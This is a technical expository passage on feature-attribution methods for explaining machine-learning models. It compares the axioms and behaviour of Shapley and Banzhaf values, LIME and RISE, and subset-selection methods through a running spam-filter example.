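With four features, the Shapley kernel gives a weight of 1/4 to subsets with one or three features and 1/8 to those with two. For the empty set and the full set, the formula divides by zero. This amounts to an infinite weight, so the fit has to match u(∅) and u(N) exactly. The Shapley values of the spam email therefore predict 0 points with no words and 31 with all four, but they are less accurate for subsets in between. For an email with just A and B, they predict 16 points, while the all-of model gives 0 and the any-of model gives 24.

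The Banzhaf fit has no such constraint. For the all-of model, its constant is −6, so it predicts −6 points for the empty email and 19 for the full one. For the any-of model, the constant is 12, and the predictions are 12 and 37. The two fits differ only in this constant, which an explanation that reports just the four scores leaves out.

In both models the Banzhaf fit accounts for 52% of the variance in the sixteen values, and no other additive model can do better when all subsets count equally. Marichal and Mathonet extended this result by showing that the weighted Banzhaf values give the best additive approximation when each feature is present with probability p. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* draws on this extension and also fits terms for pairs of features, to capture some of what an additive model misses. Pair terms would reduce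 the error in the any-of model but not eliminate it, because its three words interact as a group.

*InstaSHAP* uses the same idea to check Shapley values for a whole dataset. The analyst trains an additive model on the data and compares its accuracy with that of the model being explained. If the two are about equal, Shapley explanations are generally trustworthy for that dataset. If the additive model is much less accurate, *InstaSHAP* advises caution. It found a large gap in experiments on classifying birds in photographs. A gap could also mean that the additive model was badly trained, so failing the check is weaker evidence than passing it.

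### LIME and RISE

LIME, one of the best-known explanation methods, fits an additive model to the outputs for randomly altered inputs. Covert and colleagues point out that it leaves the user to choose the weights π, and also a penalty that discourages large or numerous scores. LIME is therefore a family of aggregators. With equal weights and no penalty it gives the Banzhaf value, and with the Shapley kernel and no penalty it gives the Shapley value. Weights that strongly favour nearly complete inputs should push its scores towards leave-one-out. (Fitting LIME to a sample of subsets also saves model evaluations, but that affects how well it estimates the scores and not which scores it aims at.)

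The penalty can change an explanation a lot. A common penalty grows with the sum of the absolute scores and is used to set many of them to zero. If all sixteen subsets count equally, it shrinks every score in the example by the same amount, stopping at zero. A penalty strong enough to subtract 6 points would leave D with a score of 1 and A, B and C with zero. The explanation would then include only D, although the other three words account for 24 of the email's 31 points.

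RISE explains image classifiers by repeatedly hiding random regions of an image and scoring each region by the classifier's average output when that region is visible. In its experiments, each region had a 50% chance of being hidden. A feature's Banzhaf value equals the mean value of the subsets that contain the feature minus the mean value of those that don't. Covert and colleagues observe that RISE calculates only the first of these means, and that its developers did not have the Banzhaf value in mind.

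At a 50% chance, the two methods are closer than this description suggests. Half of all subsets contain the feature, so the overall mean of u lies midway between the two averages, and the RISE score equals the overall mean plus half of the Banzhaf value. Since the overall mean is the same for every feature, RISE ranks features in the same order as Banzhaf does, apart from sampling error. The scores themselves look different:

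| Word | Banzhaf, either model | RISE, all-of model | RISE, any-of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C, each | 6 | 9.5 | 27.5 |
| D | 7 | 10 | 28 |
| A fifth word that the filter ignores | 0 | 6.5 | 24.5 |

RISE gives the two filters different scores only because the any-of model has a higher average output. The differences between the words' scores are the same in both. The last row is a reason not to read RISE scores as amounts of credit, since a word with no effect gets 24.5 points in the any-of model. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) uses the same kind of average to show how a plausible score can fail to divide up a total. In its example, three players who produce 8 together receive 4.25, 5 and 6, which add up to 15.25.

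## In what sense is the Shapley value fair, and does that sense suit explanations?

The objections to reading RISE scores as amounts of credit assume rules about how to divide credit. Game theorists call such rules axioms, and they call a division fair if it satisfies a chosen list of them. Covert and colleagues compare aggregators by these five:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to u(N) − u(∅). The name has nothing to do with computing time.
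- Symmetry: two features get the same score if they make the same marginal contribution to every subset that contains neither of them.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes the value gets a score of zero.
- Additivity: if u is the sum of two functions, each feature's score is the sum of its scores for those two functions.
- 2-efficiency: if two features merge into one, so that they are always present or absent together, the merged feature's score is the sum of their separate scores.

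*The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) illustrates additivity with a classifier tested on two datasets, where u measures how well the classifier fits the data. A feature's score on the pooled data must then equal the sum of its scores on the two datasets.

| Aggregator | Symmetry | Dummy | Additivity | Efficiency | 2-efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
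| Adding one feature to an empty input | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Shapley value | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Banzhaf value | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| RISE | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |

Subset selection is missing from the table because it produces no scores for the axioms to constrain. Covert and colleagues found that selection methods satisfy some analogous properties, but too few to single out one method.

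### Shapley's uniqueness theorem

Shapley proved in 1953 that exactly one rule satisfies efficiency, symmetry, dummy and additivity. Interaction terms make the proof short. Any function u is the constant u(∅) plus one term for each group T, which adds m(T) when all t members of the group are present and nothing otherwise. No feature changes the constant, so it earns nobody any credit. For the rest:

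1. Take a single term. Features outside T never affect it, so the dummy axiom gives them zero.
2. The members of T all play the same role, so symmetry gives them equal shares. By efficiency the shares add up to m(T), so each member gets m(T)/t.
3. By additivity, a feature's score for u is the sum of its shares of all the terms.

These steps allow only one result, the Shapley value in the form derived in the previous section. The Shapley value does satisfy all four axioms. Efficiency holds because the marginal contributions in any one order add up to u(N) − u(∅), so their averages over all orders do too. The other three axioms follow directly from the formula.

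Anyone who accepts all four axioms has to accept the Shapley value, even if order is irrelevant, because the axioms don't involve order. The choice therefore depends on whether to accept the axioms. A rule of thumb from research on voting, which Sankowski repeats in *Can algorithmics be useful in machine learning?*, instead bases the choice on order, with Shapley used when order matters and Banzhaf when it does not.

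Each axiom is necessary for the theorem. If any one of them goes, another rule satisfies the remaining three:

| Axiom dropped | Another rule that now qualifies | A, B and C in the all-of model | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Banzhaf value | 6, 6, 6 | 7 |
| Symmetry | Marginal contributions in the fixed order A, B, C, D | 0, 0, 24 | 7 |
| Dummy | Equal shares for every feature | 7.75 each | 7.75 |
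| Additivity | Equal shares for every feature that ever changes the value | 7.75 each | 7.75 |

The last two rules differ when the email contains a fifth word that the filter ignores. That word gets 6.2 points under the first of these two rules and none under the second.

Other lists of axioms lead to the Shapley value. *Interpretable feature subset selection* (2020) uses one by the economist Peyton Young, who kept efficiency and symmetry but replaced dummy and additivity with marginality. Marginality requires a feature to get the same score in two functions whenever its marginal contributions are the same in both. For SHAP, the best-known family of Shapley-based explanation methods, *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) also proves uniqueness without additivity, using a restricted form of the condition that a feature's score must not fall when its marginal contributions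 rise.

### Mergers and the Banzhaf value

The Banzhaf value has a similar theorem, with 2-efficiency in place of efficiency. The theorem also needs a stronger dummy axiom, under which a feature that adds the same amount to every subset gets exactly that amount, as D gets 7. With the weaker axiom, a rule that gave every feature zero would also qualify.

Only the second step of the proof changes. Merging two members of a group of t leaves a group of t − 1, and 2-efficiency makes their two shares add up to the merged member's share in the smaller group. Each extra member therefore halves the share, giving the Banzhaf share of 1/2^(t−1).

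Ehud Lehrer gave a set of axioms for the Banzhaf value in 1988, based on merging players, and Andrzej Nowak's 1997 version drops the additivity axiom. Sankowski prefers Hans Haller's 1994 axioms, which use "proxy agreement" instead of mergers. Under proxy agreement, when one player acts on behalf of another, who then no longer has any effect, the sum of their two values must stay the same.

Suppose the spam filter's designers treat A and B as a single phrase. In the all-of model, the 24 points then depend on two features, the phrase and C, and each gets 12 under both rules.

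| Features in the all-of model | A and B together, Shapley | C, Shapley | A and B together, Banzhaf | C, Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C separate | 16 | 8 | 12 | 6 |
| A and B merged | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Under Shapley, the merger lowers the combined score of A and B by four points and raises C's by four. Under Banzhaf, the combined score of A and B stays at 12, but C's score doubles although C itself hasn't changed. 2-efficiency thus protects only the combined score of the pair that merges. It also doesn't cover merging three features at once, because a single feature made of A, B and C scores 24, while their separate Banzhaf values add up to 18. Merging in two steps doesn't avoid this, because C has already gained 6 points by the second step. The Shapley total stays the same in this case, as 8 + 8 + 8 is 24.

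People often have to decide what counts as one feature, and not only with words and phrases. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) discusses a dataset that contains the same information twice. Suppose that under the conditional rule, knowing only an applicant's income or only their gender leaves a lending model's expected score unchanged, while knowing both raises it by 12. Each has a Shapley value of 6. Now add a column that always matches gender. Income's Shapley value rises to 8, and gender and its copy get 2 each, so the total for gender falls from 6 to 4 even though the model makes the same predictions. Two auditors who disagree about whether to list the extra column would report different amounts of reliance on gender.

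With Banzhaf values, gender and its copy get 3 each, so the auditors would agree on a total of 6. They would still disagree about income, whose value rises from 6 to 9.

### Rescaling Banzhaf values

Software for displaying explanations often expects scores that add up to the prediction. The normalised Banzhaf value achieves this by multiplying every score by the same factor:

ψᵢ × [u(N) − u(∅)] / Σ ψⱼ,

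where the sum runs over all features. In the all-of model the factor is 31/25, so A, B and C get 7.44 each and D gets 8.68.

This breaks additivity. The filter can be split into one part that gives the 24 points and another that gives D's 7. Rescaling the first part on its own gives A, B and C 8 points each, and the scores for the second part already add up to 7. Under additivity, the combined scores should be 8, 8, 8 and 7. Rescaling the whole filter moves D's score away from its exact value of 7 only because it spreads the first part's shortfall over all four words.

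Rescaling can also be impossible or reverse the signs. If D subtracted 18 points instead of adding 7, the email would score 6 but its Banzhaf values would add up to zero, so no factor could make them add up to 6. If D subtracted 20, the factor would be −2, so A, B and C would each get −12 and D would get +40, even though D lowers the score.

Adding the same amount to every score instead of multiplying would preserve additivity, but it would give credit to words the filter ignores. Shapley's theorem implies that any rule whose scores add up correctly but are not Shapley values must violate symmetry, dummy or additivity.

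In 1998, René van den Brink and Gerard van der Laan found five axioms for the normalised Banzhaf value and five for the Shapley value. The two sets share four axioms: efficiency, null player out, the additive game property and independence of irrelevant permutations. The fifth differs only in how it treats a player who acts for others. After listing the axioms, Sankowski asks his audience, "Do these axioms sound strange?" Since both values have axioms, having them does little to set a rule apart, and mathematicians can often find a set for a rule that already exists.

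### Families of values

Dropping one axiom at a time produces families of rules. Covert and colleagues point out that Shapley, Banzhaf and leave-one-out are all probabilistic values, meaning each score is a weighted average of the feature's marginal contributions, with nonnegative weights that add up to one. Robert Weber showed in 1988 that a rule has this form if it satisfies additivity and the stronger dummy axiom and never gives a negative score to a feature that never lowers the value. The weights may differ between features. Adding symmetry makes them depend only on the size of the subset, and such rules are called semivalues. The biased-coin version of the Banzhaf value is also a semivalue.

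Keeping efficiency and giving up symmetry leads to random-order values instead. *Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) describes these as expected marginal contributions when some orders of adding features may be more likely than others. The Shapley value is the case where all orders are equally likely, and it is the only rule that is both a semivalue and a random-order value.

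Weighting the orders unequally is useful when someone knows something about the features that u doesn't contain. Kumar and colleagues discuss a proposal by Christopher Frye and others to allow only orders in which causes come before their effects. Suppose A causes B to appear in an email, so A must always come before B. In the all-of model, the 24 points go to whichever of A, B and C comes last, so A gets 0, B gets 16 and C gets 8. In the any-of model, they go to whichever comes first, so A gets 16, B gets 0 and C gets 8. This rule gives the two filters different scores, which Shapley and Banzhaf can't do, but the scores depend on a claim about causes that we can't confirm from the filter. Kumar and colleagues regard this sensitivity to prior knowledge as a significant limitation.

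Il Idrissi and colleagues also describe the Harsanyi set, where the analyst chooses how each group's members share its interaction term. In the all-of model, giving half of the three-word term to A and a quarter each to B and C would produce scores of 12, 6 and 6, which still add up to the correct total.

### A full account of the prediction

Efficiency is the axiom with the most obvious appeal for explanations. If a loan applicant's predicted risk is 31 points above the average, scores that add up to 31 account for the whole difference. Banzhaf values leave 6 of the all-of model's 31 points unassigned, and leave-one-out assigns 48 too many. Covert and colleagues argue on these grounds that, among the aggregators they compare, the Shapley value gives the most complete explanation. They add that the choice between efficiency and 2-efficiency may depend on the use.

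Il Idrissi and colleagues think that efficiency is critical because it ties the scores to the quantity under study, but that the other axioms do little to justify the Shapley value for machine learning. In their view, SHAP's main appeal is that it decomposes a prediction, and any rule whose scores add up to the right total does that. They therefore recommend designing new efficient rules for particular purposes.

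In one of their examples, a model adds two independent inputs and ignores a third, which has correlation ρ with the first. Using Shapley values to divide the output's variance gives the third input a share of ρ²/4, or about 20% when ρ is 0.9. Proportional marginal effects, another efficient rule, gives half to each input the model uses and nothing to the third.

A defender of the Shapley value can reply that efficiency alone permits too many ways of dividing the score. Giving each of the four words 7.75 points accounts for the email's whole score, but so does giving all 31 points to D. Other axioms have to rule out such divisions. An analyst who chooses weights for each purpose could also choose them to suit a preferred answer. Il Idrissi and colleagues themselves note that giving all orders equal probability is the maximum-entropy choice, which assumes least about the order, so the Shapley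 value is a reasonable default when there is no particular reason to favour one feature over another.

Values that add up to the correct total for one input are also a poor guide to other inputs. Zhang, He and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations*, imagine a system that recommends 4 units of insulin for a patient with three positive test results, and gives the results weights of 1, 1 and 2. The doctor asks what the system would recommend without the third result, and expects about 2. The system recommends 3 and gives the first two results weights of 1.5 each. The spam filter's Shapley values are just as unreliable when some of the email's words are missing.

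Zhang and colleagues call an explanation method consistent if it gives the same explanatory function for every input. They prove that no method can always be consistent, efficient and interpretable, because a single function that matched the model's output on every input would be the model itself, which is too complicated to interpret. In place of efficiency they propose "truthfulness", which requires the explanation to capture exactly the part of the model that consists of terms people can read, and to leave out the rest. If the readable terms are a constant and one term per feature, the truthful explanation is the additive fit that weights all subsets equally. Its scores are the Banzhaf values, so this argument gives some support to Banzhaf over Shapley. Allowing more terms, such as pairs of features, would reduce what the explanation leaves out.

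Proponents of efficiency can accept the theorem, because an explanation of one prediction is not meant to predict the others. The insulin system's first explanation correctly accounts for 4 units and its second for 3. But the doctor in the example wants to know about other cases, as people asking for explanations often do, and the total doesn't help with those.

### Fair to the function or to the model?

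The axioms apply to u, which depends on the removal rule as well as the model. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows how much the removal rule matters. Its example model takes two inputs, x and y, and returns y², so x has no effect. In nearly all the data x is 1 and y is 1 or 2, and the average output is 2.5. The case to explain is a rare one in which x and y are both 5, so the output is 25. Under the conditional rule, knowing that x is 5 identifies the case and raises the expected output from 2.5 to 25. Knowing that y is 5 does the same. The two inputs are therefore symmetric in u, and each has a Shapley value of 11.25.

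No axiom has failed, because x does change u. The dummy axiom requires a zero score only for an input that never changes u, so an input that the model ignores can still get a non-zero score. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in a linear model of diabetes that used only three of its ten features, where the conditional rule gave non-zero scores to the other seven. In an extreme case, where each of the patient's feature values occurs nowhere else in the data, any single feature identifies the patient, and all the features get equal scores whatever the model does. Different versions of the Shapley value give very different results for the same model, and Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that this makes the uniqueness result meaningless.

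A model's Shapley values also depend on which output is being explained. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that switching between the model's probability, log-odds and final decision could change the sign of a feature's score and which feature ranked as most important.

Sundararajan and Najmi's remedy is to use the baseline rule and state the axioms for the model itself. A feature that the model never uses then gets zero, and converting a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit leaves its score unchanged if the baseline is converted too. They call this version Baseline Shapley and prove a uniqueness result for it. The analyst still has to pick a baseline, which the uniqueness result does not determine. Gevaert and Saeys also propose axioms about the model's behaviour, and work out which removal rules and aggregators guarantee them.

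Defenders of the conditional rule, such as Chen and colleagues, can answer that x does carry information about the output, so 11.25 is not a mistake. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) gives a reason for caution, since scores that credit irrelevant variables can mislead scientists who use them to choose which variables to study.

Changing the aggregator wouldn't fix the example. The Banzhaf values are also 11.25 each. Leave-one-out gives x zero, but it also gives y zero, because either input identifies the case without the other. So Sundararajan and Najmi's criticism is a good reason to report the removal rule and the output along with the scores, and to avoid describing Shapley values as the unique explanation of a model, but not a reason to prefer another aggregator.

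### Does additivity belong in a definition of fairness?

Efficiency, symmetry and dummy are easy to defend as requirements of fairness. Additivity is harder to defend because it compares scores across different functions. Kumar and colleagues quote a game theory textbook by Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein, who call additivity "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two". *Feature Importance* (2023) likewise says there is no reason to expect importance to be additive when features interact.

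Kumar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that multiplies its inputs, which are independent and average zero. If the inputs are 1, 2 and 12, the output is 24. Hiding any of them makes the expected output zero, so each gets a Shapley value of 8 despite their different sizes. In the researchers' view, equal scores are as uninformative here as they would be for a model that adds its inputs.

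In this example, though, symmetry and efficiency require equal shares even without additivity, because the function u is zero for every subset except the full one, as with the 24 points in the all-of model. Equal scores also seem defensible, since the output depends as much on the presence of the 1 as of the 12. Someone who wants to know how the output responds to small changes in each input needs a different measurement.

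Additivity also has practical uses. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, and with an additive rule the forest's scores are the averages of the trees' scores. Sundararajan and Najmi defend additivity as a way to preserve any linear structure in a model. Kumar and colleagues concede that some such constraint seems necessary even for a linear model, because without one a rule could give equal shares to all features with any effect, regardless of the sizes of their coefficients. Anyone who objects to additivity can instead derive the Shapley value using Young's marginality, though marginality also compares scores across functions.

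### Choosing features and changing outcomes

*Shapley values for feature selection* (2021) argues that the axioms can work against a common use of scores, deciding which features to keep. In the any-of model, A, B and C have Shapley values of 8 and D has 7, so keeping the two highest-scoring words means keeping two of A, B and C, which gives 24 points. Keeping A and D would give 31. With ten interchangeable words instead of three, each would have a Shapley value of 2.4, and someone keeping only the highest-scoring word would choose D and get 7 points instead of 24. This happens because symmetry and efficiency divide the credit among the interchangeable words. Ranking by Banzhaf values happens to give the best pair with three interchangeable words, but it would fail too if D were worth only 5 points.

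A defender can say that the axioms are about dividing credit, which is a different task from choosing a team. This seems right, but it means that the Shapley value's fairness is no reason to use it for feature selection. *Feature Importance* asks, "What does a Shapley value of 7.2 mean?" It is an exact average of marginal contributions, but not the effect of any one decision. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) adds the logical objection that features irrelevant to every minimal explanation can score higher than relevant ones.

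Kumar and colleagues raise a similar concern about how people explain events. They take an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton in which a beetle grows long wings if the temperature is right and it has at least one of two mutations. Lipton holds that people prefer to cite the temperature, because it is necessary and neither mutation is. When both mutations are present, leave-one-out matches this preference by giving temperature all the credit. The Shapley value gives temperature two thirds and each mutation a sixth, which still puts temperature well ahead and has the advantage of showing that the mutations had some role. The better answer presumably depends on whether the listener already knows about the mutations.

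Kumar and colleagues also cite a study by Harmanpreet Kaur and others in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP and trusted it too much. Another study they cite, by Hilde Weerts and others, found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct. Neither result is specific to the axioms, and people might well misunderstand Banzhaf values in the same way.

Scores can be especially misleading for people who want to change an outcome. Kumar and colleagues give the one-input model 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a standard normal distribution. The average output is 0 and the output at x = 1 is 2, so the Shapley value of x is 2. A person with that positive score might try to raise x further, but any change to x lowers the output. The model 2x has the same average output and the same output at x = 1, so x again scores 2, but here raising x increases the output. With a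 single feature, efficiency alone determines the score, so no rule that satisfies efficiency can distinguish the two cases.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques, Pang Wei Koh and Been Kim, 2024) proves a much more general result about methods that are complete (another word for efficient) and linear (additive, with the property extended to multiples of a function). For moderately rich classes of models, such methods can do no better than random guessing at some common tasks, including working out how a model behaves near an input and how a person could get a different result. SHAP is one of the paper's examples.

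The theorem is about what can happen in a class of models, so it doesn't show that Shapley values are uninformative about every model in use. Defenders can also say that the scores describe the effect of hiding features, not of adjusting them. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first, then running the model on inputs chosen for that task. For the sender who can delete one word, this amounts to leave-one-out. Banzhaf values are not complete, so the theorem as stated does not cover them, but they don't guide the sender any better.

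## What does choosing a best subset tell a reader that scores do not?

The Shapley and Banzhaf values give the all-of and any-of models identical scores, but the models differ in the smallest set of words that scores at least 24 points. The all-of model needs A, B and C together, while any one of them is enough in the any-of model. Subset selection methods search for sets like these. They find features that matter as a group, without trying to divide the credit within the group.

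Covert and colleagues reduce the published methods to five objectives, each of which chooses a subset S containing |S| features:

- Smallest sufficient subset: minimise |S| subject to u(S) ≥ t, where t is a threshold that the user sets.
- Best subset of size k: maximise u(S) subject to |S| = k.
- Size penalty: maximise u(S) − λ|S|, where λ is a price for each feature.
- Smallest destructive removal: minimise u(N \ S) + λ|S|, so that little of the output survives without S.
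- Combination: maximise u(S) − γu(N \ S) − λ|S|, where γ sets how much the destructive side counts.

For the spam email, with t = 24, k = 3, λ = 7.5 and γ = 1, the objectives choose these words:

| Objective | All-of model | Any-of model |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest sufficient subset | A, B and C | Any one of A, B and C |
| Best subset of size 3 | A, B and C | D and any two of A, B and C |
| Size penalty | A, B and C | Any one of A, B and C |
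| Smallest destructive removal | Any one of A, B and C | A, B and C |
| Combination | All four words | All four words |

Covert and colleagues connect the size penalty to excess, a game theory term for a group's value minus the total credit given to its members. If every word in the all-of model gets 7.5 points, A, B and C together get 22.5, while their value as a group is 24. Their excess of 1.5 is larger than any other group's.

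The two models are duals, so destroying the output of one filter takes the same words as preserving the output of the other. This is why the size penalty and the destructive removal give mirror-image answers. Weighting preservation and destruction equally (γ = 1) gives both models the same answer, because u(S) − u(N \ S) equals u(S) + u*(S) − u(N), which doesn't change when a function is swapped for its dual. An analyst who uses this weighting therefore can't see the difference between the models that subsets can otherwise reveal.

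### Replacing the yes-or-no choice with a mask

An image cut into 14 by 14 patches has about 10^27 subsets of 20 patches, so nobody can try them all. Meaningful Perturbations, which Fong and Vedaldi introduced in 2017, solves an easier problem. It gives each feature a number between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no, and these numbers together form a mask. The search for a destructive removal runs roughly as follows:

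1. Give every region i of the image a mask value mᵢ. A value of 1 leaves the region sharp, 0 blurs it completely, and values in between blur it partly.
2. Run the classifier on the resulting image and add a penalty of λ × Σ(1 − mᵢ) to its output. The sum measures the total amount of blurring and takes the place of |S|.
3. Calculate the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each mask value. One backward pass through the network produces all of these effects at once.
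4. Move every mask value slightly in the direction that lowers the total, and repeat until the values settle.
5. Report the regions with the lowest mask values as S.

The published method includes further penalty terms. Extremal Perturbations, a 2019 successor, searches for a region of fixed area that preserves the output, so the user chooses the area instead of a penalty on area. Covert and colleagues argue that blurring does not fully hide a feature, because a large, smooth object such as a mountain remains visible.

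Gradients can also lead the search to a poor answer. For the spam filter, let each mask value be the probability that a word stays in the email, and use the size penalty with λ = 7.5. The expected score in the all-of model is then 24 × m_A × m_B × m_C + 7 × m_D. If every mask value starts at 1/2, the expected score rises with m_A at a rate of 24 × 1/4 = 6, which is A's Banzhaf value. This is less than the penalty of 7.5 per word, so the search lowers all the values and ends with an empty email. If every value starts at 1, the rate for A is 24, its leave-one-out score, and the search correctly keeps A, B and C.

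The any-of model causes a different problem. When we start from the full email, the values of A, B and C fall together and stop at about 0.44 each. Rounding them to the nearest whole number deletes all three words, although keeping one would preserve 24 points. Small random differences in the starting values would break the tie, so that one word is kept.

A greedy search avoids fractions by adding or removing features in steps. Minimal image representation, for example, removes groups of features as long as the probability of the correct class stays high. But greedy methods can also go wrong. In the all-of model, a search that adds one word at a time picks D first, and then no other single word raises the score.

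### Training a network to choose

A mask search starts again for every image. L2X ("Learning to Explain") instead trains a selector network that takes the whole input and outputs k features. A second network, the surrogate, receives only those features and predicts the original model's output. Training on many inputs brings the surrogate's predictions as close as possible to the original model's. The selector can then explain a new input in a single pass. INVASE trains a similar selector but penalizes the number of selected features, so that number can vary between inputs.

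The user has to trust both networks, because u(S) now comes from the surrogate instead of the model under study. A selector that trains alongside its surrogate could also encode the spam score in its choice of word, for example by picking D when the score is high and A when it is low. The surrogate could then predict the score from which word it received, even if the word itself had little to do with the score. REAL-X uses a size penalty, as INVASE does, and trains its surrogate differently from L2X.

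### How hard is it to find the best subset?

None of these methods guarantees the best subset. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, prove that for some versions of the problem a guarantee is out of reach. They study classifiers with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no answer. Suppose we keep the features in S at their actual values and flip a fair coin for each of the others. S is δ-relevant if the classifier still gives its original answer with probability at least δ:

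P(Φ(y) = Φ(x) | y_S = x_S) ≥ δ,

where Φ is the classifier, x is the actual input and y is the partly random one.

Suppose the spam filter flags any email that scores at least 20 points. In the all-of model, keeping A and B gives a 1/2 chance of a flag, and keeping A, B and C makes it certain, so the smallest 0.9-relevant set is A, B and C. In the any-of model, seven of the eight combinations of A, B and C lead to a flag, so the empty set is 0.875-relevant. The explanation therefore contains no words at δ = 0.85 and one word at δ = 0.9.

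Wäldchen and colleagues prove that deciding whether a δ-relevant set of at most k features exists is NP^PP-complete for any δ with 1/2 ≤ δ < 1, which puts it well beyond practical computation in the worst case. The problem is hard because there are many candidate sets and because the probability for each one is hard to calculate. If a small error in δ is acceptable, sampling mostly takes care of calculating the probabilities, but there are still many sets to search.

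Finding even a nearly smallest set is hard. Unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest size, for any α above 0. The full set of d features is always within a factor of d, so the best possible guarantee is hardly better than not selecting at all. Exact Shapley values are also hard to compute, but Wäldchen and colleagues note that efficient approximations exist in some cases.

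Similar results cover other models:

- For decision trees, finding the smallest set that guarantees the prediction is NP-hard, as Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025) note in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*.
- For a common type of neural network, *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) shows that even approximating the smallest set within a factor slightly below √d is NP-hard under the baseline rule.
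- For classifiers that copy the answer of the most similar known cases, *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) finds that the problem is NP-complete in some settings and harder in others.

A more modest goal is a set that meets the δ requirement but would fail it if any single feature were removed. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) gives polynomial-time algorithms for finding such sets for decision trees and several other kinds of classifier. Such a set may still contain a much smaller one that meets the requirement, because keeping an extra feature can lower the probability of the original answer. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) proves that, for neural networks and tree ensembles, ruling out all such smaller sets is also intractable when the replacement values come from a dataset. These are worst-case results, and a particular model may be much easier.

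### Why not take the highest scores?

Scores are often easier to estimate than best subsets, so an analyst might calculate them and keep the top k features. The table shows the points that remain when the analyst does this for the spam email.

| Words kept | All-of: best subset | All-of: top Shapley | All-of: top Banzhaf | Any-of: best subset | Any-of: top Shapley | Any-of: top Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
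| 1 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 24 | 24 | 7 |
| 2 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 31 | 24 | 31 |
| 3 | 24 | 24 | 7 | 31 | 24 | 31 |

As the previous section noted, Shapley's top two words in the any-of model duplicate each other. Banzhaf's top two avoid this, but its top three in the all-of model are D and two other words, which together score 7, while A, B and C together score 24. Leave-one-out ranks the words as Shapley does in the all-of model and as Banzhaf does in the any-of model, so it also fails to pick the best subset at some sizes.

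Better scores wouldn't solve the problem. In the all-of model, the best single word is D, but the best three words are A, B and C. No ranking can produce both, because its top three words always include its top word. In the any-of model, the order A, D, B, C would give a best subset of every size, but a scoring rule that satisfies symmetry can't produce it, because it must give A, B and C equal scores.

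### Ties, thresholds and missing grades

A selection method run on the any-of model might return only A, although B or C would do equally well. Covert and colleagues warn that choosing one of a group of correlated features may mislead users. The sender of the email might delete A and find that the score is still 31.

Listing every minimal sufficient set would fix this for the spam filter, which has only three. Larger models can have far too many to list. Huang and colleagues construct a decision tree with 3k features and 2^k minimal sufficient sets, so a tree with 30 features has 1,024.

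The chosen subset also depends on the settings. If the threshold t rises from 24 to 25 points, D joins the smallest sufficient subset in both models. If t falls to 7, the smallest sufficient subset in the all-of model is D alone. The size penalty selects A, B and C in the all-of model only if λ is between 7 and 8. A lower λ selects all four words, and a higher one selects none. An analyst can avoid hiding the choice of setting by reporting the best subset of every size, along with its value.

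A subset also doesn't show how much each word contributes. If all four words are on the list, the reader can't tell that D adds 7 points to any email while A adds either 24 or nothing. If the list contains only A, B and C, the reader doesn't learn that D had any effect.

### Sufficient reasons and the case against SHAP

Researchers in logic-based explanation use a strict version of sufficiency. An abductive explanation, or sufficient reason, is a minimal set of features whose actual values guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take. Minimal means that no feature can be dropped. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that can change the prediction if their values change. For the flagged email, the all-of model has one abductive explanation, {A, B, C}, and three contrastive ones, {A}, {B} and {C}. For the any-of model, the abductive and contrastive explanations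 are swapped. In general, the abductive explanations are the minimal sets that share a feature with every contrastive explanation, and vice versa.

A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation or, equivalently, to at least one contrastive explanation. D is irrelevant to the flag in both models, although it adds 7 points to the score. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, work through a decision tree with four yes-or-no features, all set to 0. By checking every subset, they find that the only abductive explanation is features 2, 3 and 4 together, so feature 1 is irrelevant. Changing any one of features 2, 3 and 4 flips the prediction. They argue that Shapley values can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* had already made this criticism in February 2023.

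Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a particularly small example. A model has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each equal to 0 or 1 with equal probability. If x₁ is 1, the output is always 1. If x₁ is 0, the output is 1.5 when x₂ is 1 and −0.5 when x₂ is 0. The case to explain has both inputs equal to 1. Averaging over the unknown inputs gives these values:

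| Inputs available | Expected output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.75 |
| x₁ | 1 |
| x₂ | 1.25 |
| Both | 1 |

The Shapley value of x₁ is half of (1 − 0.75) plus half of (1 − 1.25), which is 0. The Shapley value of x₂ is half of (1.25 − 0.75) plus half of (1 − 1), which is 0.25. Yet x₁ = 1 guarantees the output by itself, and x₂ is irrelevant.

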